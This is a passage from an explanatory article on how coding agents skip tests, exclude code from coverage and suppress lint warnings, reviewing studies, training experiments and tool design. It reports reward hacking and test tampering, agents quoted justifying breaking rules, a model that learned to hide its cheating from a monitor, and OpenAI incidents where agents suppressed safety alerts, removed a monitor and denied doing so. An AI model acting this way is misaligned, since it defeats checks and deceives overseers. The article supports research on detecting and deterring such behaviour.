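The agents' testing rate is ten percentage points higher than people's in both projects but lower in the pooled figures, because most of the agents' work is in project B, where everyone tests less. The real data followed a similar pattern. Agents changed tests more often than people in 272 of the 391 repositories and less often in 114, but much of their work was in repositories with little testing.

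Pooling can also exaggerate a difference. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that, across all repositories, 36% of agents' commits that touched tests added mocks (simplified stand-ins for real components), compared with 26% of other commits that touched tests. Within the same repositories, the figures were 36% and 28%, so the gap shrank by a fifth. The finding that agents add nine times as many `any` declarations as people also comes from pooled data, and nobody has repeated that comparison within projects.

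Milanese's team compared agents with people within repositories and adjusted for the size of each change, but not for the type of task. The difference they found may therefore partly reflect developers giving agents the tasks that are easiest to test. Results also varied a lot across repositories, and in an estimated 30% of them, agents changed tests less often than people did.

### Tests that lose every assertion

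Other researchers have found coding agents changing a failing test's expected value to make it pass, or deleting the test. Milanese and colleagues therefore looked for tests that could detect wrong behaviour before the pull request but not after it, the plainest sign of weakening. They call the part of a test that detects wrong behaviour an oracle. A test has an oracle if its own code contains an assertion, checks that the program called a mock correctly, or declares that it expects an error. A test without one fails only if the program crashes.

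Such losses were rare. Agents' pull requests removed the last oracle from 458 of the 57,858 tests they modified (0.79%), and people's removed it from 1,658 of 336,752 (0.49%). By those percentages, agents were 1.6 times as likely to do it. But the model that compares them within repositories gives an odds ratio of 0.008, which would mean that agents' odds of doing it in a typical repository are less than 1% of people's.

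The two results conflict because a few projects account for most of the losses. The model estimates that agents lose oracles far less often than people in a typical repository, but more often in roughly one repository out of five. On the model's logarithmic scale, the average difference between agents and people is ln 0.008 = −4.8, and the standard deviation between repositories is 6.3. A difference above zero means that agents lose oracles more often. Zero is 4.8 / 6.3 = 0.77 standard deviations above the average, and about 22% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The evidence that agents did worse was fairly clear in seven repositories, and there was no repository where they clearly did better.

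The authors concluded that they could not tell from their data whether agents weaken tests more often than people do. Besides the variation between repositories, a few pull requests lost many oracles at once, which the model could not properly account for. The authors also did not read the affected tests. In some of them, a developer or an agent may have moved the assertions into a shared helper function, which would leave the test as strong as before.

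Agents removed or rewrote an assertion in 14.0% of the tests they modified, and people did so in 13.9%. These figures don't distinguish corrections from attempts to hide a bug, since either could give an assertion a new expected value. They also would not include skips, because disabling a test leaves its assertions in place.

The team ran JNose, a tool that detects 21 kinds of "test smell", or poor test design, including ignored tests. The paper doesn't discuss ignored tests by name. Only two categories differed significantly between agents and people after correction for multiple comparisons, and neither involved ignored tests. This is weak evidence that the two groups disable tests equally often, since the study was not designed to detect small differences in something so rare.

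All of these results concern merged pull requests. If an agent deletes a failing test and the reviewer rejects the change, or has the test put back before merging, the deletion never appears in the data. Projects tend to merge a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of people's, so the study probably misses more bad changes from agents than from people. But review may not have filtered out much, since the median agent pull request in the sample was merged 0.6 hours after it was opened, compared with 9.7 hours for people's.

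### What people exclude from coverage

When developers disable tests, coverage usually falls. In *What Code is Deliberately Excluded From Test Coverage, and Why?*, Wilson (2021) recalls spending eight months raising the coverage of a web application above 90%. A year after leaving the job, Wilson learned that the developers had disabled tests one by one as they changed features. Coverage had dropped so far that they no longer reported it. They could have kept the figure higher by excluding the untested code from the measurement.

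Wilson's article reviews a study by Andre Hora of coverage exclusions in 55 Python projects. Twenty of the projects (36%) deliberately excluded code, in 534 places. Conditional statements accounted for 42% of the exclusions and error handling for 29%. Much of the excluded code was hard or pointless to run in a test, such as debugging code, code for another platform, or defensive checks for things that should never happen.

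Hora also looked in code comments and commit messages for reasons for excluding code. The most common was that the code was already untested (22%), followed by its being low-level (20%) or complex (15%). Other reasons were that the code was legacy, parallel or trivial. The first reason is circular, since coverage tools exist to point out untested code. Complexity is also a weak reason, because bugs are most likely in complex code.

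Developers added 75% of the exclusions when they created the code and the other 25% later, after a median of 24 days. The later ones look more suspicious because somebody may have added them in response to a disappointing coverage report. Timing is a less useful clue with agents, because an agent can write a function, run the coverage tool, see that the total is too low, add `# pragma: no cover` and commit everything together. The project's history would then show that the exclusion had been there from the start.

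### How exclusions raise the coverage figure

Suppose a program has 1,000 statements and its tests execute 850 of them, so coverage is 85%. If someone excludes 60 of the 150 unexecuted statements, the tool divides by 940 instead of 1,000:

850 / 940 = 90.4%

The change would now meet a 90% coverage requirement, although nobody has written a test. If tests execute *c* of *n* statements, excluding *u* unexecuted ones changes coverage from *c* / *n* to *c* / (*n* − *u*). To reach a target *t*, a developer has to exclude at least *n* − *c* / *t* statements. With 850 of 1,000 statements executed and a target of 90%, this is 1,000 − 850 / 0.9 = 55.6, so excluding 56 statements is enough.

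Reaching 90% without excluding code would take tests that execute 50 more statements, which is close to the 56 that would otherwise have to be excluded. Excluding code takes far less work, since two or three comments, each covering a whole function, might remove all 56 statements, and so might one pattern in the configuration file. *Coverage.py regex pragmas* explains that third-party plugins can set such patterns too.

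Exclusions can also lower the coverage figure. If the tests executed all 60 excluded statements, coverage would fall to 790 / 940 = 84.0%. *Finding unneeded pragmas* describes a script that can list excluded statements that the tests execute.

Whether 90.4% or 85% is the better description depends on what the 60 statements do. If they are debugging code that never runs in a test, counting them makes the tests look worse than they are. In a follow-up study, *Excluding code from test coverage*, Hora (2023) found that exclusions can reduce the number of statements that tests need to cover and that developers can use them to refine the measure. But if the 60 statements handle failed payments, 85% is more useful because it shows the team that important code is untested.

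### How well tests cover agents' changes

*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral et al., 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by five agents, 532 in Java and 4,350 in Python. Of the 4,387 that changed the program itself, 49.6% also changed tests.

For the merged pull requests in projects they could build, 213 in Java and 1,664 in Python, the researchers measured how many of the lines added by agents were executed by tests. If the agent had changed any tests, they ran the suite twice, once with those changes and once without:

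| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Added lines that existing tests execute | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| Where the agent changed tests: average coverage without its changes | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Where the agent changed tests: average coverage with its changes | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Pull requests in which the agent's tests raised coverage | 23 of 64 | 136 of 605 |

In almost two thirds of the Python pull requests, the existing tests executed none of the lines the agent added. A passing test run is weak evidence that such a change works, even if nobody has skipped a test or excluded code from coverage.

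This study has no human comparison, so the low Python figures may reflect the projects more than the agents. In the Java projects that Milanese's team could build, tests executed 51.3% of the new lines in agents' pull requests and 48.1% in human ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The team did find a gap in pull requests that changed only tests, where agents' tests covered 44.5% of the classes they exercised and people's tests covered 55.6%, but only 11 repositories had pull requests of both kinds.

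Dipongkor's team also found that agents deleted 82 tests and added 31 in Java pull requests where their test changes did not raise coverage and the existing tests had not already covered everything. This may still be consistent with Milanese's finding that agents delete tests less often than people, because Milanese's team counted pull requests with at least one deletion, while Dipongkor's counted deleted tests in at most 41 pull requests. One or two large clean-ups could explain most of the 82.

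Error handling was the least tested code. Tests missed 81.0% of the lines that agents added inside error-handling blocks in Python and 86.0% in Java, though the Java figure is based on only 43 lines. People often exclude this kind of code from coverage. An agent that has to raise a project's coverage will therefore find many of the untested lines where an exclusion looks normal, and a reviewer may not question it.

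### The missing count of skips and exclusions

No published study appears to count the skip markers or coverage exclusions that agents write. Existing studies of agents' tests address other questions, and some use measures that would hide these markers.

Dipongkor and colleagues calculated coverage as executed lines divided by the sum of executed and missed lines. By default, a line marked `# pragma: no cover` counts as neither. If an agent added ten lines and tests executed four of them, coverage would be 40%. Marking the other six this way would raise it to 100%.

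Skipped tests could also affect this study's results. In 74.8% of the Python pull requests whose tests brought no gain, the agent had added new tests that didn't execute the lines it had changed. The researchers identified new tests by name, so they would have counted a test even if the agent had marked it to be skipped as soon as it wrote it. They would also have counted a test that was skipped for a legitimate reason, such as needing a database that their machines didn't have. The researchers say they don't know why these tests brought no gain, and nobody has checked how many of them ran.

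Researchers could produce the missing count by searching existing collections of pull requests for new markers such as `@Disabled`, `pytest.mark.skip` and `pragma: no cover`. They should compare agents with people within each repository and include rejected pull requests as well as merged ones. They should also run each newly skipped test on the code from before the pull request. If the test passed then but fails with the new code, the agent has probably skipped a test that its own change broke, which needs a much better explanation than skipping one that was already failing.

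## What pushes agents toward exemptions

Agents probably add exemptions partly because the people who train and instruct them often judge the work by whether the checks pass, and an exemption gets code past a check just as a fix does. Most experiments on this idea involve cruder shortcuts, such as rewriting a test or returning the exact answer needed to pass it. Researchers call these shortcuts reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure of a task without achieving the task's purpose.

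### What a fix and an exemption earn

Companies train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more common. Suppose an attempt earns one point if every check passes and nothing if any check fails. A fix succeeds with probability *q* and costs *c* in effort, while an exemption costs *e* and always gets past the check. The expected payoffs are:

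- Fix the code: *q* − *c*
- Add an exemption: 1 − *e*
- Leave the check failing and report the problem: 0

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for a passing check and loses points for effort. A fix that works four times out of five and loses 0.2 for effort earns 0.60 on average, while an exemption that loses 0.01 earns 0.99. Even with no penalty for effort, an exemption would earn more than any fix that sometimes fails. The agent doesn't need to calculate this, because training reinforces whatever scored well. A prompt such as "get the build passing" creates a similar incentive.

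Now suppose a reviewer catches a share *d* of unjustified exemptions, and each time the agent loses its point and pays a fine *f*. An unjustified exemption then earns 1 − *e* − *d*(1 + *f*), and fixing the code pays better if

*d* > (1 − *e* − *q* + *c*) / (1 + *f*) = 0.39 / (1 + *f*)

Without a fine, the reviewer has to catch more than 39% of unjustified exemptions. A fine of one point halves that to 19.5%.

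A simpler deterrent is to charge for every exemption, justified or not. This table compares a charge of 0.5 points with a reviewer who imposes no fine but rejects half of the unjustified exemptions and, by mistake, 5% of the justified ones:

| | Only passing counts | With the reviewer | With the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix or rewrite the code | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Unjustified exemption | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
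| Justified exemption | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Report the problem | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both deterrents give agents more reason to fix the code than to add an unjustified exemption. But the flat penalty also encourages them to rewrite correct code to clear a false positive when the rewrite is easy, because it applies whether or not the warning is right.

Neither deterrent is enough when no fix can work, for example because the test itself is wrong. Trying to fix the code then loses 0.20 points and reporting the problem earns nothing, while an unauthorised exemption still earns 0.49. One remedy is to give accurate reports 0.5 points, so that reporting narrowly beats the exemption. Somebody would have to check the reports, though, or agents would learn to give up on any task whose fix earns less than 0.5.

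### Evidence from training

Direct evidence on skips comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, which trains coding models on tasks built from GitHub pull requests and uses test results as the reward. The team's paper, *The Verification Horizon* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), lists seven behaviours that could earn this reward without the intended debugging. One of them, "test-oracle tampering", occurred in 3.7% of the model's attempts and includes adding a skip or xfail marker, weakening an assertion and changing an expected output. Another, changing the set-up around the tests, including which tests run, occurred in 8.25%. The team did not report skips separately.

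Neither behaviour seemed to improve the success rate. Attempts that tampered with the test oracle succeeded 47.3% of the time and those that changed the set-up 41.5%, compared with 60.0% overall. This may be because the team had already closed known loopholes in the training environment. Agents may also tamper mostly on tasks they are failing anyway, which would lower the success rate even if tampering helped. By contrast, attempts that retrieved a published solution succeeded 72.3% of the time.

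The team then added a monitor that examined each attempt's commands, network use and edits, and reduced the reward for suspicious attempts. On average across three benchmarks, the model trained without the monitor triggered it in 37.8% of attempts, and the model trained with it did so in 1.3%. The share of attempts that solved the task without triggering the monitor was 40.2% without monitored training and 60.5% with it. This is good evidence that penalizing detected shortcuts changes what a model learns. However, the monitored patterns mostly involved looking up existing solutions, so the result may not carry over to skip markers. The same monitor was also used to measure success, so solutions that used shortcuts it missed were counted as legitimate.

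Penalties can also teach a model to hide what it is doing. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, in which a monitor detected reward hacking in coding tasks by reading a model's written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and trained hard against it, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions in its reasoning, which lowered *d* in the payoff comparison.

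Some training tasks reward only shortcuts. Wang and colleagues found one whose entire instruction was "do-while loop", but whose tests also required two unrelated operators. Another had a test that expected a misspelled message, so a correct solution would fail. An honest attempt at such a task is unlikely to pass, so if any attempt passes, training will probably reinforce a shortcut. The researchers built a filter to remove such tasks.

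Agents can also pass the visible tests without any exemption and still leave the work unfinished. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests of individual features and hidden tests that combined those features. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests but scored lower on the hidden ones, and on the largest tasks the gap reached 100 percentage points. The paper treats the gap as a measure of reward hacking. Some of it is probably ordinary failure, since an agent can build each feature in good faith and still not get them to work together. Either way, an agent rewarded only for the visible tests has no incentive to close the gap.

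### When the tests contradict the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* by altering the tests in existing programming tasks to conflict with the written specification. In one task, a function had to count certain integers. The correct count for one input was 2, but the altered test expected 3. Agents had instructions to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any agent that passed must have violated its instructions.

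On tasks from real code repositories, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when the researchers had changed one expected value in the tests, and 54% of the time when they had instead added an assertion that contradicted an existing one. On short, self-contained problems with one changed value, it passed only 2.9% of the time. Claude models cheated mainly by editing the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. The study did not separate skips from other edits to tests, and the models it tested are now more than a year old.

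On the short problems, the prompt's wording greatly affected how often agents cheated. The loosest prompt instructed agents to implement the specification and pass all the tests without modifying them. Contradictory tests made this impossible, and an agent might reasonably have been unsure which instruction to disobey. But GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o3, still cheated more than 85% of the time under the next prompt, which didn't require them to pass the tests. The strictest prompt, which instructed agents to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, reduced cheating to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. On the real repositories, a stricter prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

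One reason may be that the standard set-up made agents keep going for a fixed number of turns, with feedback after each failed submission. Zhong and colleagues therefore let an agent that found an error in the task end the run at once by submitting a phrase that flagged the error for a human. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, but the effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. The option also slightly reduced performance on the original, solvable tasks.

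Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested a similar idea on newer models. Eight models attempted nine problems whose tests were defective, five times each, for 360 runs per condition. Some runs included a tool for reporting problems to an independent authority, and some included a written policy against editing tests and hard-coding answers:

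| Condition | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| One sentence against reward hacking in the prompt | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool only | 15.0% |
| Policy only | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and policy | 5.3% |

With both in place, six of the eight models stopped cheating, and the remaining 19 cases all came from two Gemini models. Agents solved about as many problems as before, which suggests they were not using the tool as an excuse to give up. The 23.6% baseline does not represent models in general, because Gomez screened 14 models and dropped the six that cheated less than 8% of the time.

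The policy cut the number of runs with hard-coded answers from 50 to 12, but the number with edits to test files only from 35 to 23. Adding a skip marker also means editing a test file, so the policy may be less effective against exemptions too.

The need for an honest way out has also come up in practice. In an internal security evaluation at OpenAI, agents faced tasks that were impossible as configured, looked for workarounds and eventually broke into the production systems of another AI company. According to Gomez, OpenAI's review listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among four contributing patterns. It proposed rewarding agents in training for identifying a broken task and stopping, which would give reporting a reward above zero.

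### How much a written rule helps

Clearer prohibitions usually reduce cheating without ending it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on cybersecurity exercises and found that stricter written rules cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under the stricter rules, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test infrastructure.

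*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a student report from Uppsala University, shows how an agent can read a rule and still break it. The agents had to set up code repositories so that the tests would run, but each repository needed a package they had no legitimate way to obtain. They could make the tests pass only by writing a stand-in for the package or changing the tests.

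In SetupX, an existing system, agents used stand-ins in all 16 runs without a rule against them. When the prompt forbade stand-ins and told agents to report the problem instead, they still used them in 15 of 24 runs. Putting the rule in the repository's contributor guide had even less effect (21 of 24 runs, compared with 24 of 24 without it), partly because many agents never opened the file.

In the logs, agents justify breaking the prohibition. One noted that the rule barred it from writing a stand-in, then decided to write one anyway, calling it "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround". Another quoted the rule, acknowledged that it should report failure, then concluded that it was only "providing the missing dependency". This reasoning shows that the agents had seen the rule, though it may not reveal the real cause of their behaviour.

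Matter also built a simpler agent and tried Gomez's policy and reporting tool on it. Used separately, neither had any effect on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated in all 16 runs each. The policy mentioned fake data but not stand-in packages. Once Matter added a rule that named them, cheating fell, and it fell further when the agents also had the reporting tool. The table sets these results beside those from the other experiments:

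| Experiment | No rule or a weaker one | Stricter rule | Stricter rule and a way to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5 on real repositories | 66% | 54% | 9% |
| Gomez, eight models | 23.6% | 9.7% | 5.3% |
| Matter, Qwen3.5-Plus | 16 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Matter, GPT-5.6 Luna | 16 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Kouremetis, 22 models | 33.0% | 8.5% | Not tested |

The rows can't be compared with one another because their tasks, models and rules differ. But in every row that covers both conditions, agents cheated less with the stricter rule and a way to report the problem than with the stricter rule alone. When the rule was vaguer, adding a way to report the problem did not always reduce cheating. With Gomez's original policy, Qwen3.5-Plus cheated in all 16 runs whether or not it had the reporting tool.

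Matter's result also suggests that a general ban on "bypassing tests" might not stop an agent from using exemptions. An agent that would never delete a test might not consider an xfail marker or a new configuration file entry a bypass. An instruction is more likely to work if it names the markers it covers.

The rest of the prompt matters too. A third system, Repo2Run, urged its agent to make the tests pass and repeated the reminder after every step. The tests still passed in 13 of 16 runs, even with the rule, the reporting tool and an automatic stop after a report. When Matter removed the reminder and replaced the main prompt with one that put less emphasis on passing tests, the cheating stopped. Either change could have been responsible, since both were made together. The experiment covered one model and two impossible repositories.

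### What agents take as permission

Most instructions don't mention exemptions. An agent then has to guess what its user would accept, and Vaid's experiments show that this guess can easily change. Across 17 preregistered experiments, 20,111 agents worked on programming problems that each contained one faulty test. The instructions forbade the only kind of code that could pass that test. An agent could obey by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault.

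When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% broke the rule. Vaid then told some agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. The statement did not mention the ban, but 30 of the 68 agents who read it cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in an otherwise similar set-up without it. Of the experiments described here, this comes closest to isolating the incentive, because it added only a statement of what the system would accept.

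Agents also took cues from one another. When a shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Agents sometimes gave the acceptance as their reason. In one experiment, telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the cheating rate from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but the record still showed later agents how to pass the test, and 59 of the 172 who saw a cheat there also cheated.

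A `noqa` comment in merged code is also an accepted example, so Vaid's results make it more plausible that agents copy existing markers. But the comparison is limited, because the cheats broke an explicit rule and most markers do not.

An exemption that a project has already accepted is evidence of what the project tolerates, but it isn't permission from whoever has the authority to waive the check, which might be the team that owns the code or, for a security rule, the security team. The user who sets the task may lack that authority, and so may another agent. A project can require approval for new markers. If it doesn't, the agent has to work out whose consent it needs.

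*OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) recounts two incidents from OpenAI's own report that show how this can go wrong. In the first, a researcher asked an agent to collect employee feedback from Slack, a workplace chat service, and not to post anything there while searching. When the software monitoring the agent for misbehaviour stalled, the agent concluded that the ban on posting did not cover automatic safety alerts. A second agent, working under it, agreed and warned against silencing them. The first agent then changed its mind and ordered that the alerts be suppressed. The monitor kept recording problems, but no person received an alert.

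In the second incident, a user asked an agent to copy part of a system from a reference pull request without changing the user's existing tools. Another agent had already told it never to disable the monitor. When the agent delegated the work, it softened this rule to monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code, and both agents took that as permission to remove the monitor. The change also replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required its absence. The agent did not mention any of this, and when the user asked, it denied removing the monitor.

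In both incidents, the agents applied an instruction about one thing to another that its author had probably never considered. In the second, the rule also got weaker as one agent passed it to the next. Removing a monitor and reversing a test are tampering rather than exemptions, but the same kind of inference could easily produce an unjustified marker. For example, an agent told to match the style of a neighbouring module might copy its `# nosec` comments as well.

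According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation yet. Over-persistence could account for the removal of the monitor, but it does not explain the false denial. The company plans to test whether its models fail to understand why monitoring matters or tend to evade monitoring in particular.

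Agents may also forget a rule during a long task. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to remember helped. It also trained them to take fewer unwanted actions without permission.

### When bypassing a check is reasonable

These experiments may overstate how often agents misbehave, because some classify defensible actions as cheating. Gomez counted any edit to a test file as reward hacking, even if the test was wrong and the agent's solution was right. A developer who finds a wrong expected value normally corrects it, and no policy document prohibited test edits in the baseline runs. Test edits accounted for 35 of the 85 baseline cases. The other 50 involved hard-coded answers, which are much harder to defend.

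Matter counted a run as cheating whenever the tests passed, so an agent that wrote a stand-in package and clearly said so would have received the same label as one that didn't disclose it. Developers often write stand-ins for components they can't run. This can be good practice when they are open about it, but it is misleading to present the result as a working installation.

The Qwen team's list of suspicious behaviours has the same problem. In one of its examples, an agent working on the web browser qutebrowser planned a marker that would skip certain tests on library versions that lacked the feature being tested. The researchers warn that such cases can be legitimate.

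Agents may also add markers because people do. Language models learn from human code, which contains many suppressions, skips and coverage exclusions. An agent that writes `# pragma: no cover` beside an error handler may just be writing what often appears there. In Kim and colleagues' sample of disabled tests, the most common reason for disabling a test was that it failed and developers were still working on the bug. An agent that skips a failing test is therefore following a human habit.

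Researchers could test whether agents suppress warnings out of habit or to get a passing result by giving them two copies of a project, with an ESLint rule set to "warn" in one and "error" in the other. The agents would see the same messages in both, but a violation would fail the run only in the second. Habit should lead agents to add about as many suppression comments to each copy, while trying to pass should lead them to add more to the second.

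Most of these experiments also used tasks that agents could not complete honestly. The right outcome for such a task is a failing check with an explanation, or an exemption from someone with the authority to grant it. When Gomez ran the models on nine problems with sound tests, the rate of reward hacking was close to zero. That fits Milanese and colleagues' finding that tests in merged code rarely lose all their assertions. The high rates on impossible tasks are much better evidence of what agents do when they are stuck than of what they do in routine work.

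### Cheating rates by model

Current models differ enormously in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. It covers 20 models, including these five:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
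| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The low rates among the top agents show that training on tests does not have to produce frequent cheating. But these figures do not measure exemptions alone. The tests described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) count tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files and deleted a large file that another team was still using. A model could avoid all such behaviour and still suppress warnings too readily, since adding a marker is permitted and breaks no obvious boundary.

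A model's ranking can also change with the setting. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. But Vaid cites other experiments in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied its teammates' reward hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A team would therefore learn more about how freely an agent uses exemptions by testing it on the team's own code, with the checks and instructions it will work under.

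## How an exemption marker should be designed

A team can't easily change how readily a model uses exemptions, but it can choose which markers its tools accept. A well-designed marker names the rule it silences, covers little code, includes a reason, and triggers a report once it no longer suppresses anything. Such a marker can still be unjustified, but it hides less and is easier for a reviewer to judge. Many tools can enforce some of these properties, though usually only if the project turns on an option.

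### Naming the rule

A marker that names no rule can hide problems its author never saw. In an example from mypy's *Error codes for optional checks*, a class has an attribute called `name` that should hold text:

```python
f.nme = 42  # type: ignore
```

The programmer expected mypy to report a type error for the number and suppressed that error. But the line also misspells the attribute, and the marker hides that error too. With `# type: ignore[assignment]`, mypy would report that the class has no attribute `nme` and suggest `name`. An optional mypy check, `ignore-without-code`, reports every marker that lacks an error code.

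ESLint accepts a bare `eslint-disable` comment, which turns off every rule. Projects can forbid this with ESLint Community's *eslint-plugin-eslint-comments*. Its recommended settings include *no-unlimited-disable*, which requires each disable comment to name a rule. For Go, the standalone nolintlint program by default requires each `//nolint` comment to name a linter. golangci-lint, which runs many Go linters together, includes nolintlint but leaves that requirement off.

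A name can also be too broad. Rust's lint attributes must name a lint, but the name can be `warnings`, a group that Rust's *Diagnostic attributes* describes as covering every lint set to warn. TypeScript's markers can't name an error. As a partial substitute, typescript-eslint's *ban-ts-comment*, an ESLint rule for TypeScript projects, lets a project require descriptions to follow a pattern such as "TS1234 because...". The compiler treats the error code in the description as ordinary text, so the marker still hides any other error on the next line.

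Reviewers also have trouble with codes such as `F401` unless they look them up. Ruff's newer `ruff: ignore` comments can use the name `unused-import`, though only in preview mode. Astral's *noqa-comments (RUF105)* describes an optional rule that prompts developers to switch to these comments.

### Limiting the scope

Most of the suppressions that Hu and colleagues caught hiding additional warnings covered a whole file. Narrower markers would have hidden fewer of them, but small differences in placement can change how much code a marker covers. Astral's *The Ruff Linter* gives this example, in which Ruff would otherwise warn about unused arguments:

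```python
# ruff: ignore[ARG001]
def foo(
    arg1,
    arg2,
):
    pass
```

Above the function, the comment covers both arguments. On its own line between `arg1` and `arg2`, it would cover only `arg2`.

Ruff also lets developers exempt a range of lines with a pair of comments, `# ruff: disable[E501]` and `# ruff: enable[E501]`. If they forget the closing comment, the exemption continues to the end of the enclosing block, which at the top level means the rest of the file. Rule RUF104 reports unclosed ranges. Range comments must list at least one code, but Ruff also accepts the shorter `# ruff: noqa`, which silences every rule in the file.

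Coverage.py lets a project define a text pattern for pairs of comments that exclude the code between them. Its documentation warns against patterns that match as much text as possible, because in a file with several pairs, such a pattern could exclude everything from the first opening comment to the last closing one.

A broad marker is sometimes better than a narrow one. If a generated file has 500 style warnings, one marker for the file is easier to review than 500 line markers and probably no riskier. A developer can also limit an exemption to certain builds. In the Rust forum thread *Don't allow, expect! (and be reasonable)*, one user described exempting unused imports only when an optional feature is off. A build with all features on still reports imports that nothing uses.

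### Requiring a reason

If a marker doesn't give a reason, the next developer has to guess whether it is safe to remove. ESLint lets developers write a reason after two hyphens but doesn't require one, and Oakes notes that its automatic fix deletes the reason along with an unused marker. The comments plugin has a rule that requires a reason, but Ota's *require-description* lists the rule as outside the recommended settings. The standalone nolintlint requires an explanation by default, while golangci-lint doesn't. Rust has an optional `reason` field, and its linter Clippy can warn when the field is missing.

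The recommended settings of typescript-eslint are stricter. They reject `@ts-ignore` and accept `@ts-expect-error` only with a description of at least three characters, so "Bug" is long enough. The `strict` settings raise the minimum to ten characters, which rules out "TODO" but still allows "needed here".

A length limit doesn't separate good reasons from bad ones. The Rust thread's example, "I just like them, okay?", may be an honest and sufficient reason to suppress a naming rule, but it would be a poor reason to suppress a security warning.

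### Markers that expire

About half of the suppressions in the ten projects Hu and colleagues studied suppressed nothing. A self-expiring marker prevents useless suppressions from building up by producing a warning or error once there is nothing left to suppress.

In TypeScript and Rust, whoever adds a marker can make the tool report it once it is no longer needed by choosing `@ts-expect-error` over `@ts-ignore`, or `#[expect]` over `#[allow]`. Mypy, ESLint, Ruff and Pylint can check all of their markers across a project for ones that are no longer needed, including those added years ago. A project-wide check is more reliable because it doesn't depend on each author's choice.

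Clippy has a rule that suggests replacing `allow` with `expect`. But according to Klocwork's *RS.CLIPPY.ALLOW_ATTRIBUTES*, which reproduces Clippy's documentation, the rule ignores `#![allow(...)]`, which developers usually use for global exemptions. An author can therefore satisfy the rule by making the exemption broader.

Expiry works badly when the same code has to run under several versions of a language or tool. A contributor to the Rust thread described a block that needs the keyword `unsafe` on older compilers but not since version 1.92.0. Only newer compilers warn about the unnecessary keyword, so an `expect` marker would be fulfilled on those but not on older ones. Mypy has the same problem with modules that exist only in some versions of Python. Its documentation suggests adding `unused-ignore` to the marker's list of codes, which exempts the marker from the check for unused markers.

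Tools also miss some unused markers. Mypy doesn't report them in code that it considers unreachable. In Rust, an expectation for a group of lints is satisfied if any one of them is triggered. Astral's *unused-noqa (RUF100)* explains that Ruff's check ignores codes it doesn't recognise, since another tool may use them. It also warns that the automatic fix can delete a Pylint marker that follows a `noqa` on the same line, unless a second `#` separates them.

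For tests, the equivalent is a strict xfail. Ganssle (2021), in *How and why I use pytest's xfail*, argues that a good bug report contains much the same thing as a good test, so a developer can add the reproduction to the test suite and mark it as an expected failure. With `strict=True`, the run fails if that test unexpectedly passes. Pytest 9 added a general strict mode that turns on this and other checks, according to release notes quoted in Arch Linux's *chore(deps): update dependency pytest to v9*.

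A strict xfail doesn't suit a flaky test, because the run would fail whenever the test passed. It can also expire only if the test runs, so an xfail with `run=False` can't expire, and neither can an ordinary skip.

Coverage exclusions don't expire either, but developers can search for unneeded ones. In August 2025, Coverage.py developer Ned Batchelder published an experimental script for this, described in *Finding unneeded pragmas*. The user lists the exclusion patterns to examine, and the script prints each matching line that ran during the tests. It doesn't read the project's existing patterns, because some exclusions mean "this never runs" and others mean "we don't care whether this runs". Batchelder excludes `__repr__` functions, which produce debugging text, for the second reason. The script gives false alarms for `if TYPE_CHECKING:`, because Python runs the `if` line but not the code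 inside.

Even a working expiry check reports a marker only after the problem it hides has disappeared. If a marker hides a real bug that nobody fixes, it can go unreported for ten years.

### A blanket marker rewritten

In `prices.py`, the example from the start, `average` asks for a list but receives a tuple. Suppose the developer had silenced mypy with a blanket marker:

```python
week = average((5.0, 4.0))  # type: ignore
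```

A better version names the error and explains why the call is safe:

```python
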